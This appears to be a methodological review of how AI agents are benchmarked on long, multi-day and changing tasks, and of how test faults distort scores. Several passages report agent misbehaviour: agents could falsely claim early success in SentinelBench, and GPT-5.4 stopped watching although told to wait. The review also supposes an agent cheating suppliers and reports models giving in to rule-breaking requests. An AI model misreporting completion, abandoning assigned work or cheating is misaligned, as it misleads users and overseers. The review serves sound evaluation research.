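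Having less time per task could explain part of the decline. Six hours allows 30 minutes per task with 12 tasks, but less than eight minutes with 46. The agents may also have done much of the work one task at a time, since nothing in the test forced them to leave a task unfinished and return to it. The study therefore measures the effect of a heavy workload more than the effect of switching.

The gains from CORPGEN do not show that separating the tasks solved the problem either. When the team added CORPGEN's parts to UFO2 one at a time, in sessions grouped by program, planning and context management raised the number of completed tasks from two to four out of 46. The largest gain, from four to seven, came from showing the agent examples of similar tasks it had completed. Such examples could help just as much with one task as with 46. To measure the effect of workload, evaluators could score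 the same 12 tasks at every load and allow the same time for each.

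## Work that continues over many rounds or days

An agent that maintains a program for a month builds on its own earlier changes, while the users, data and surrounding software may also change. Testing this longitudinal performance is different from testing long tasks, which the best-known measure of sustained AI work uses.

### How long is a long task?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and H is the horizon, the curve has the form

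P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, and each task is a single, self-contained episode. Completing a 16-hour task doesn't show that an agent can come back the next day, take a new request and build on what it made.

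Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues write in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that the horizon has roughly doubled every seven months, from four seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test is nearly too easy for the best models. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

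The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 if the human completion times were off by as much as individual people differ. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

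METR updated its time horizon measure in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. These additions address the shortage of long tasks, but each task still tests a model within a single episode.

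### Do errors multiply?

If a job has n steps that must all succeed, each with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^n. With 99% success per step, an agent would complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. Like the earlier example of 20 rounds, this assumes that errors are permanent and independent.

If the agent instead notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, each step leaves a lasting error only 0.1% of the time. The chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

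The result also changes when errors are not independent. Suppose an agent gets every step right in 95% of jobs, and in the other 5% it gets each step right only 80% of the time. Its average success per step is still 99%, but it finishes 95% of the jobs because the errors are concentrated in a few of them. Real errors do cluster. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

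Errors can also make later errors more likely, which reduces how much of the later work is usable. This does not change the chance of a flawless job, since the first lasting mistake already rules that out. A longitudinal test therefore needs to measure both how long an agent works before its first failure and how well it performs afterward.

### One program, many requests

*SWE-EVO* (2025) tests agents on long individual tasks, although it resembles a longitudinal test. An agent receives the description of a new software release, which may combine several changes, and must implement it without breaking existing behavior. The tasks have an average of 793 tests each for such breakage. GPT-5 solved 21% of them, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). But Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Milestone* that the evaluator resets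 the code before every task. The lower score shows that large changes are hard, but it doesn't measure how well agents build on their own work.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests sustained work with 26 programming tasks, each lasting 5 to 15 rounds, for 227 rounds in total. The agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout each task. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one task in detail, in which the agent writes a tool that builds software from several parts. In round 1, when one part fails, the tool must continue with the parts that don't depend on it. In round 5, the user changes the default so that a failure stops any new work, and asks for an option that restores the old behavior.

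After each round, a program tests all the requirements still in force, including those from earlier rounds. If any test fails, the run ends and every later round scores zero. Each agent gets four attempts at a task, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it. As a control, the agent also attempts each round once, starting from a correct reference solution to the earlier rounds.

When models continued their own work from round to round, the share of tasks passed across 13 models fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3 and 21.3% in round 5. When they started from the reference code instead, the success rate stayed between 52% and 57% in rounds 3 to 8, so the later rounds were not getting harder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when starting from the reference code, with 78.9%, but came third when continuing its own work, with 44.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest when continuing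 its own work, with 54.0%.

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the widening gap to the state of the agents' own code, but the scoring rule may explain more of it. Because a failed run never resumes, the share still passing can never rise, however good the code is. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, and 79% of the model-task combinations that passed round 3 also passed round 5, or about 89% per round. That is well above the success rate when agents start from the reference code. These combinations are mostly stronger models on easier tasks, with up to four attempts, so the higher rate does not prove that working on their own code helped them. But it does make the falling curve weak evidence that their code was getting worse.

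Pass rates also varied by type of request. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of requests that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected it, and 25.0% of those that conflicted with earlier requirements. On average, tasks whose requirements were kept in a project document scored more than twice as high as other tasks. Only four tasks had such a document, and it came with the task, although *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* presents the higher scores as a benefit for agents that kept one.

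### Inherited faults, longer context or harder rounds

To find out what an early failure does to later work, the agent has to be allowed to continue. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains, nearly all of three bugs that affect overlapping code. Agents fix the bugs in order and carry on after a failure. The three versions of the test separate the possible causes of a decline. In one, the agent starts each bug from code with the correct earlier fixes. In another, it starts from its own earlier fixes but with a new conversation, and in the last it keeps the conversation as well. The table shows the percentage of bugs solved at each position:

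| Model | Starting point | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Correct earlier fixes | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| | Own fixes, new conversation | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| | Own fixes, same conversation | 61.9 | 44.7 | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct earlier fixes | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| | Own fixes, new conversation | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| | Own fixes, same conversation | 60.5 | 39.0 | 25.0 |

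The agents most likely do worse on later bugs because of the code they inherited from their own earlier work. The later bugs are not harder, since both models did better on them when the earlier fixes were correct. The growing conversation is not the main cause either. Keeping it changed the average across all seven models from 36.5% to 36.9%, and GPT-5.5 clearly benefited from it.

Working from their own code hurts agents almost entirely after a first failure. On average, agents completed 20.0% of the chains when they always started from correct code and 17.0% when they started from their own. The share of individual bugs solved fell much more, from 58.9% to 36.5%. GPT-5.5 seldom solved a bug after missing an earlier one. On its own code, it completed about 23% of the chains and solved the third bug in 28%, so roughly four fifths of its third-bug successes came in chains where it had made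 no mistake.

Part of this comes from the grading, because the tests for a later bug are taken from the project's real history, in which the earlier fixes were complete. In one chain, the official fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. It later made the right change for another bug but still failed, because the tests relied on the missing edits. Where Jin and colleagues could trace an inherited failure to a single file, omissions like this outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. They acknowledge that the agent sometimes could not have inferred the missing work from the earlier report. A human developer given the same reports might also have left it out.

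Of 663 later failures, 318 (48%) were classified as inherited because the agent solved the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of those differences in outcome are probably ordinary variation between runs.

*EvoWeb* (2026) tests 14 models on 320 successive requests for 32 web applications. The models consistently had more trouble connecting a new feature to earlier ones than building the feature itself.

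### Breaking what already works

SWE-Milestone follows larger projects for longer. It has 98 development goals from seven open-source projects, and a goal becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on. The agent keeps the same code throughout and continues even if its earlier work has faults. Each goal has two kinds of test: tests that should start passing, and existing tests that should keep passing. Deng, Chen and colleagues calculate

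recall = newly passing tests / tests that should start passing

precision = (newly passing tests + 1) / (newly passing tests + broken tests + 1)

and score the goal by the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In continuous work, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 38.0%, whereas frontier models scored over 80% when each goal started from correct code. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated goals and 21.1% in continuous work.

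The formula penalizes broken tests heavily. An average goal has 17 tests to fix and more than 6,000 to keep passing. If an agent fixes all 17 but 100 existing tests fail, its precision is 18/118, or 15%, and its score is 26%. A fault that affects fewer than 2% of the existing tests can remove most of the credit for a complete feature. Opus's recall was about 55%, so the low scores do not mean that agents built only 38% of what they were asked to build.

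The agents' total of new features kept growing at a nearly steady rate, but precision stopped improving as broken tests accumulated. Deng, Chen and colleagues followed each broken test through the later goals. Agents repaired some, but inherited failures made up a growing share of the total.

Continuing a project also reduced the number of turns agents needed early on. In the first half, after some initial exploration, they typically needed about 17% fewer turns than they did for the same goals in isolation, apparently because they already knew the code. This advantage disappeared later, when they spent more effort on debugging. The final score alone would not show the early reduction.

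### A week in a simulated office

In the tests described so far, the code changed only when the agent changed it. In an office, other people also send email, move meetings and correct spreadsheets. *ClawMark* (2026) simulates this with 100 tasks in areas such as insurance, law and human resources. Each task lasts two to six simulated workdays, and the agent has access to files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and spreadsheets.

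Each day starts with a message to the agent. A script may have changed the environment overnight, and the message mentions only some of these changes. In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage at a warehouse. A sensor log appears and someone overwrites a table of rates, but the agent learns of these changes only if it looks. It also must not approve or reject the claim before the fire department's final report arrives.

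At the end of each day, programs check the state of the files and services, with no language model judging the result. For example, a program might check whether the agent entered the right amount in a spreadsheet. There are 1,537 checks in all, about 15 per task. The main score is the weighted share of checks passed, while a stricter measure counts a task only if the agent passes every check for it.

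| Model | Weighted score | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.2 | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0 | 0% |

If checks failed independently, a model with Sonnet's score would complete a 15-check task only about 1% to 2% of the time. Sonnet completed 14%, which again shows that failures cluster. Each model ran only once, so the order of the top three could easily change.

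Models had the most trouble noticing silent changes, failing 56.5% of those checks compared with 31.6% of all checks. They also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had recorded a result in the right service. When this happens, a colleague can open the spreadsheet and find the old answer even though the agent worked out the correct one.

On the 73 three-day tasks in *ClawMark*, six of the seven models scored lower on the second day, when the first outside changes arrive. Opus fell from 80.6% to 69.0%. The paper attributes the decline to those changes, but the second day also has different work and different checks, and the agent may be held back by its own mistakes from the first day. One useful control would keep the second day the same but announce every change, to measure the effect of having to notice them. Another would start the second day from a correct first day, as ChainSWE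 does with code, to remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

### Waiting for something to happen

Some long jobs consist mostly of waiting. An agent asked to report when concert tickets go on sale can't make the sale start sooner. It has to keep checking until the sale starts, but not so often that it wastes money.

SentinelBench has 100 such tasks on ten simulated websites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a music service. In one task, the agent must watch a feed of popular songs and like any new song whose lyrics mention "subway". Each task has a script, ten minutes long by default, that sets when emails arrive, prices move or songs appear, regardless of what the agent does. The agent reports that it has finished by opening a contact page, which stops the script. A database query then checks whether the required state was reached.

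An agent could cheat by reporting success just before time runs out. To catch this, 20 of the tasks contain no triggering event, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

Maldaner and colleagues tested three models, each with two ways of waiting. A "sleep" tool paused the agent for a set number of seconds, after which the agent had to inspect the page again. A change detector checked the page every second and called the model only when the text had changed. Success rates ranged from 46% for GPT-4o with the sleep tool to 75% for GPT-5.4 with the change detector.

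A typical GPT-5.4 task cost $1.17 with the sleep tool and $0.23 with the change detector. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the costs rose to $4.65 and $0.48, and the agent completed 56 tasks with the sleep tool and 69 with the change detector. The model was the same, so the harness again accounts for much of the model's apparent ability to sustain work. GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool also failed 30% of the tasks in which nothing happened. In some, it reported that the event had not occurred and stopped watching, even though the user had asked it to wait.

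The conditions in SentinelBench stay true once they are met, so an agent that notices them late can still succeed. The benchmark does not yet include events that require immediate action, such as a stock price that dips for a few seconds.

### A business with one running score

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, combines accumulated work and a changing environment in a single job. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The score is how much money the business makes, which is easy to understand and, unlike a pass rate that stops at 100%, leaves room for very good agents to keep improving.

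The final balance gives little information about why an agent did well or badly. Suppose two agents each finish with $5,000. One earned a steady profit, while the other reached $8,000 and then lost $3,000 because it forgot that an order had already arrived and kept buying the same stock. They get the same score, even though the second has a memory problem that would probably get worse in a longer run. A third agent might reach the same balance by cheating its suppliers.

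Early luck also compounds, because money earned in the first month buys stock for the second. Evaluators therefore need several runs, and a record of stock, prices and promises to suppliers as well as the balance. They could save a copy of the simulation from just before profits fell, then restart it with the agent's records corrected. If the agent recovered, errors in its records probably caused the losses, but if it made the same losses again, its decisions were the more likely cause.

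### What simulated time leaves out

Simulations make these tests practical by compressing time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through about 360 simulated workdays in *ClawMark* in 22 hours. In real work, an agent might wait three days for a reply and find that its login has expired, its session has closed and the price it was quoted no longer applies. Some of these problems involve resuming after a stop, but they can also arise while an agent is running normally.

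Simulated colleagues are simpler than real ones, too. The user in EvoCode-Bench follows a fixed script, so an agent cannot ask what an ambiguous request means or talk the user out of a bad idea. The overnight changes in *ClawMark* do not depend on what the agent did the day before. A real colleague who received a confusing email from an agent might ask for an explanation, do the work themselves or stop trusting the agent with similar jobs. These responses can fix an agent's mistakes or make them worse, so it is hard to say whether the simulations are too harsh or too lenient.

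The tests also use the same model throughout. During a project that lasts months, a provider may update or withdraw the model, and the new one then has to continue from the old one's code and notes. The new model may perform better on average but interpret an old instruction differently, or undo a decision whose reason nobody recorded. Evaluators could test for this by changing models between simulated days and comparing the results with runs that use only the old model or only the new one.

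## Test errors that look like model weakness

The tests in the preceding sections measure weakness as a difference between two scores. A fault in the test can create or hide such a difference. For example, a rewritten question may be harder or easier than the original. More can go wrong in agent tests, because they also need a working database, someone to play the user, a harness and a time limit.

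### Wrong answer keys

A program grades τ-bench's airline tasks by comparing the final database with the expected one. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 in their reliability study. All agents were significantly more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, was also markedly better, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

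Wrong answer keys can make an agent look both overconfident and more consistent than it is. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on every task in a set of 50. It solves 24 of the 26 sound tasks and fails the other 24 because their keys are wrong. It looks badly overconfident on the full set, where it succeeds 48% of the time, but its confidence is about right on the sound tasks, where it succeeds 92% of the time. The tasks with wrong keys also fail on every run, which counts as perfect consistency, so removing them can lower the consistency score.

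In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the same 50 tasks and flagged 25. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the 25 flagged tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

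Removing half the tasks doubles a score if agents never pass the removed ones, so almost all of this rise comes from the smaller denominator. The score would also have risen if the audit had removed tasks that were merely hard, and the team did begin its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Better evidence for the audit's verdicts comes from the Amazon audit, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing theirs. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly all the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had flagged, but also flagged 12 and 9 others, respectively.

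*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A user asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The answer key requires $1,628, which includes flights the user asked to cancel.

Graders can also be too lenient. On 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and *Veritas* (2026) reports that the grader cannot distinguish a correct run from one where the agent does nothing. If a disturbance made an agent give up on one of these tasks, the score would not fall.

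Evaluators can check a grader before testing any agent by giving it the reference solution, an empty solution and a deliberately corrupted one. Only the reference should pass, and repeating the check should give the same verdicts. *Veritas* certified 138 of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way and excluded two because their verdicts changed between repeats. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. The researchers treated this as a problem with their own installation, on which an agent would have failed those tasks too.

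### Simulated customers

Hiring people for thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive, so many agent tests use a language model as the customer. The model receives a description of the customer's goal, reads the agent's replies and writes the customer's messages. It can make a competent agent fail by inventing details that are not in its instructions, contradicting its earlier statements or ending the conversation too soon, which are all error categories in *SEATauBench* (2026).

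Changing only the model that simulates the user can change an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks. GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 participants play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators were more cooperative and volunteered more information at the start. That behavior would be a serious flaw in a test such as TaxLab, from Columbia University's DAPLab, where the agent has to work out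 what a simulated taxpayer has left out and ask for it.

Zhou and colleagues measure agreement with people in several ways. For a feature of the conversation that occurs at rate M in the simulator's messages and H in people's, the score is

agreement = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48 out of 100. Another measure groups tasks of similar difficulty, compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users within each group, and averages the absolute differences. An index combines these measures with agreement on ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

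An overall average can hide gaps between results with simulated and real users, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the average gap within difficulty groups was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had never solved in five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five.

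Selection explains part of the result on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so new simulated runs would probably also have solved some of these tasks. Selection less readily explains the shortfall on the easier tasks, although each group contained only three tasks.

People in these studies were also playing a role. A participant who forgets part of the instructions can make the agent fail, so real customers might see a success rate different from 63.6%. Results also depend on who takes part. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator was a less accurate guide to the second group. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that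 covers every domain and a range of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

A cooperative simulated customer can also hide a model's weakness. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 sound τ-bench tasks in which the customer is instructed to push for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, even though their pass^5 scores were similar.

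### Automated judges

A language model can also grade the result by reading the transcript and applying a written rubric. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of the people who had talked to the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by about 55% of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

If a judge is equally generous with and without the disturbance, the bias largely cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but a bias that depends on the disturbance remains. For example, if a tool failure made the agent's messages shorter, a judge that favors long, polite answers would give a lower score even if the work was just as good.

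A program that replaces the judge may still disagree with users. People considered 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check successful, compared with about 67% of those that passed. It is unclear which is right, because customers cannot see an incorrect charge in the database and some of the checks used the faulty airline keys.

Judges also need to be tested for stability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found unstable results in LiveMCPBench, where a language model writes the rubric before grading. Grading the same transcripts several times shows how much of a score's variation comes from the judge. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend having people label transcripts that weren't used to develop the rubric, then reporting how many of the judge's findings they confirm and how many cases the judge missed.

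### Harness and budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a player completes them compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in ARC Prize's *Results* in November 2026, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

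The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its private reasoning between actions and summarizes old material when the conversation grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this mattered for the previous model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (cost) | Adapted setup (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
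| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The amount of reasoning seems to make a difference of up to 45 points on the standard setup, but almost none on the adapted one. An evaluator who saw only the standard results could easily conclude that the model needs extensive reasoning to play these games, when it was using much of that reasoning to work out the same things again.

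OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this kind of error in tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

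ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether those settings were neutral, because they may have relied on an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's offered. ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard and adapted setups. This is the right solution because the standard score shows how well a model manages with minimal memory, while the adapted score is a better guide to what customers get from the developer's own products. A harness causes errors when someone attributes its effect to the model or compares two models' scores from different setups.

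Time and token limits can cause slower work to be scored as failure. Suppose an agent can solve every task in a test, with times spread evenly between one and six minutes. With a five-minute limit, it scores 80%. If a disturbance adds one minute to every task, the score falls to 60%, although the agent could still solve every task given enough time. Rabanser and colleagues allowed five minutes per task on τ-bench and ten on GAIA. A limit in minutes also includes time spent waiting for the provider's servers, so the same agent could score lower when those servers are busy.

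To detect this, evaluators can record why each run stopped, then repeat the runs that ran out of time, in both conditions, with a larger budget. If the gap closes, the disturbance slowed the agent but did not prevent it from succeeding. Slowness may still matter to a waiting user, but it needs different remedies. No single limit is correct for every purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite cyberattack tests in which performance kept improving as the budget grew to 50 million tokens.

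### Chance

Even a sound test gives different results from one run to the next. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once normally and once with a disturbance. These counts are illustrative:

| | Passes with disturbance | Fails with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes normally** | 106 | 34 |
| **Fails normally** | 10 | 50 |

The agent loses 34 tasks and gains 10, so its score falls from 70% to 58%. With L tasks lost, G gained and n in total, the gap and its standard error are

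gap = (L − G) / n

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)² / n) / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the gap is 12 points, plus or minus 6.3. With 28 tasks lost and 16 gained, the gap is 6 points, plus or minus 6.4, and the interval barely includes zero. With one more loss and one fewer gain, it would barely exclude zero. Switch-SWE, which also has 200 tasks and ran each session once, reported gaps of about these sizes.

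Comparing the same tasks in both conditions makes the interval narrower. Easy tasks that pass both times and hard tasks that fail both times add nothing to the gap, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels. If the 70% and 58% came from two separate sets of 200 tasks, one set might happen to be harder, and the margin would be 9.3 points instead of 6.3. Reducing the margin to 6.3 points would then take about 440 tasks in each condition.

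Pairing does not remove the randomness of individual runs. Suppose the disturbance has no effect, but 88 of the 200 tasks have a 50% chance of success on every run. One run with the disturbance and one without it would differ on 44 tasks on average, 22 in each direction. Running the unchanged control twice shows how many task results change without any disturbance. Running each task five times in each condition reduces the margin of error in this example from 6.5 percentage points to 2.9.

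Running each task more times cannot make up for having too few tasks, because it reduces only the random variation within each task. It also cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

### What repeated testing costs

The number of runs is the product of tasks, variants, repeats and conditions. A test with 200 tasks, five variants of each, five repeats and two conditions requires 10,000 runs per model, compared with 200 for a one-shot test. Rabanser and colleagues needed at least 12 runs per task to cover repeats, paraphrases, tool faults and interface changes. For 191 tasks and 15 models, that is at least 34,380 runs, compared with 2,865 with one attempt per task. On ARC-AGI-3, five repeats of GPT-6 Astra's best standard configuration would cost about $130,000.

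Evaluators can save money by checking the answer keys first, since one audit serves every model they test later. Reading existing transcripts is also cheaper than producing new ones, and can reveal a broken tool or a time limit that would affect new runs too. Evaluators who can afford to repeat only some tasks should choose those tasks at random. Repeating only the tasks an agent failed would make it appear to improve, because some of those failures were bad luck.

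## Whether the scores predict performance in real work

A test with correct answer keys, enough runs and a fair time limit can still be a poor guide to how a system will do at work. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance outside the test. Universities can check it for an entrance exam by comparing students' exam scores with the grades they later earn. A similar check for AI would compare systems' test scores with how well they later do a real job.

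### What validation would require

Whether a benchmark score predicts performance in real work can depend on which outcome researchers choose to measure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A benchmark that predicts how much code developers will write may therefore be a poor predictor of how much software their firm will ship.

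Evaluators also need to record the test scores before anyone knows how well the systems do on the job. Otherwise they can adjust the test, even unintentionally, until it favors the systems that did well. The test and the job should use the same model version, harness and settings.

The study then needs enough systems. If a score and an outcome have a correlation of 0.6 across 15 systems, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.85. With 50 systems, it runs from 0.39 to 0.75. Even these intervals are too narrow if many of the systems come from the same few developers, since related models tend to succeed and fail together. A wide range of release dates is also a problem, because newer models do better on most tests and at most jobs. Across several years of releases, almost any benchmark will correlate with almost any outcome. Comparing models released within the same few months avoids most of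 this problem.

Finally, the new test has to predict the outcome better than pass@1 alone, since buyers already have pass@1. Researchers can fit an equation of this form, with and without the last term:

outcome = a + b × pass@1 + c × new score

The new score is worth having if it makes predictions more accurate for systems the researchers did not use to fit the equation. A score can correlate well with the outcome and still improve predictions very little. Suppose pass@1 and the new score each have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, so each alone explains 49% of its variance. Using both explains only 52% if the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but 65% if that correlation is 0.5.

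If Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are right that accuracy explains over 90% of the variance in robustness, a robustness score adds little information to an accuracy score. The much weaker correlations in the Princeton data suggest it could add more.

### Why stability is necessary but not enough

A score that changes whenever someone repeats the test cannot forecast much. Psychologists express this with a formula for how random error weakens a correlation:

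observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability × outcome reliability)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between systems that is real rather than random. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the outcome's reliability is 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.68 for a test with a reliability of 0.9 and about 0.45 for a test with a reliability of 0.4. Averaging more runs raises reliability, as long as the runs cover the wordings and conditions that matter.

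Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the stability of one disposition, models' willingness to take risks. In the basic question, a model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble that pays 20 tokens (here, points in a game) half the time and nothing otherwise. The sure payment ranges from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each amount 50 times. The amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure payment is its certainty equivalent. A model that only maximizes its average winnings switches at about 10 tokens, while a cautious one switches at a lower amount.

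The team repeated identical prompts and also changed details that should not matter. They swapped the order of the options, showed the eleven amounts together or separately, and changed the answer format. They wrote 37 rewordings and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens. The first column of figures is a standard deviation. The others show the largest difference between versions, leaving out the most extreme fifth of the rewordings and extra sentences.

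| Model | Repeated runs | Option order | Together or separate | Answer format | Rewording | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. The other three hardly changed. Among 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, newer and larger ones were generally more stable.

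Results for Claude Opus 5.5 show how badly testing only one wording can mislead. The team left the model out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should accept, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the prompt described the sure option first. An evaluator who tried only one order would have forecast either almost constant refusal or almost none, and the 45% average would have been wrong for either order.

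A model can also answer one question the same way every time and behave differently on the next. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10. At $10 million, it gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty, so it would take a sure $9.2 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at the highest. A fund manager who tested either model with a small sum would be misled about how it would handle the whole portfolio.

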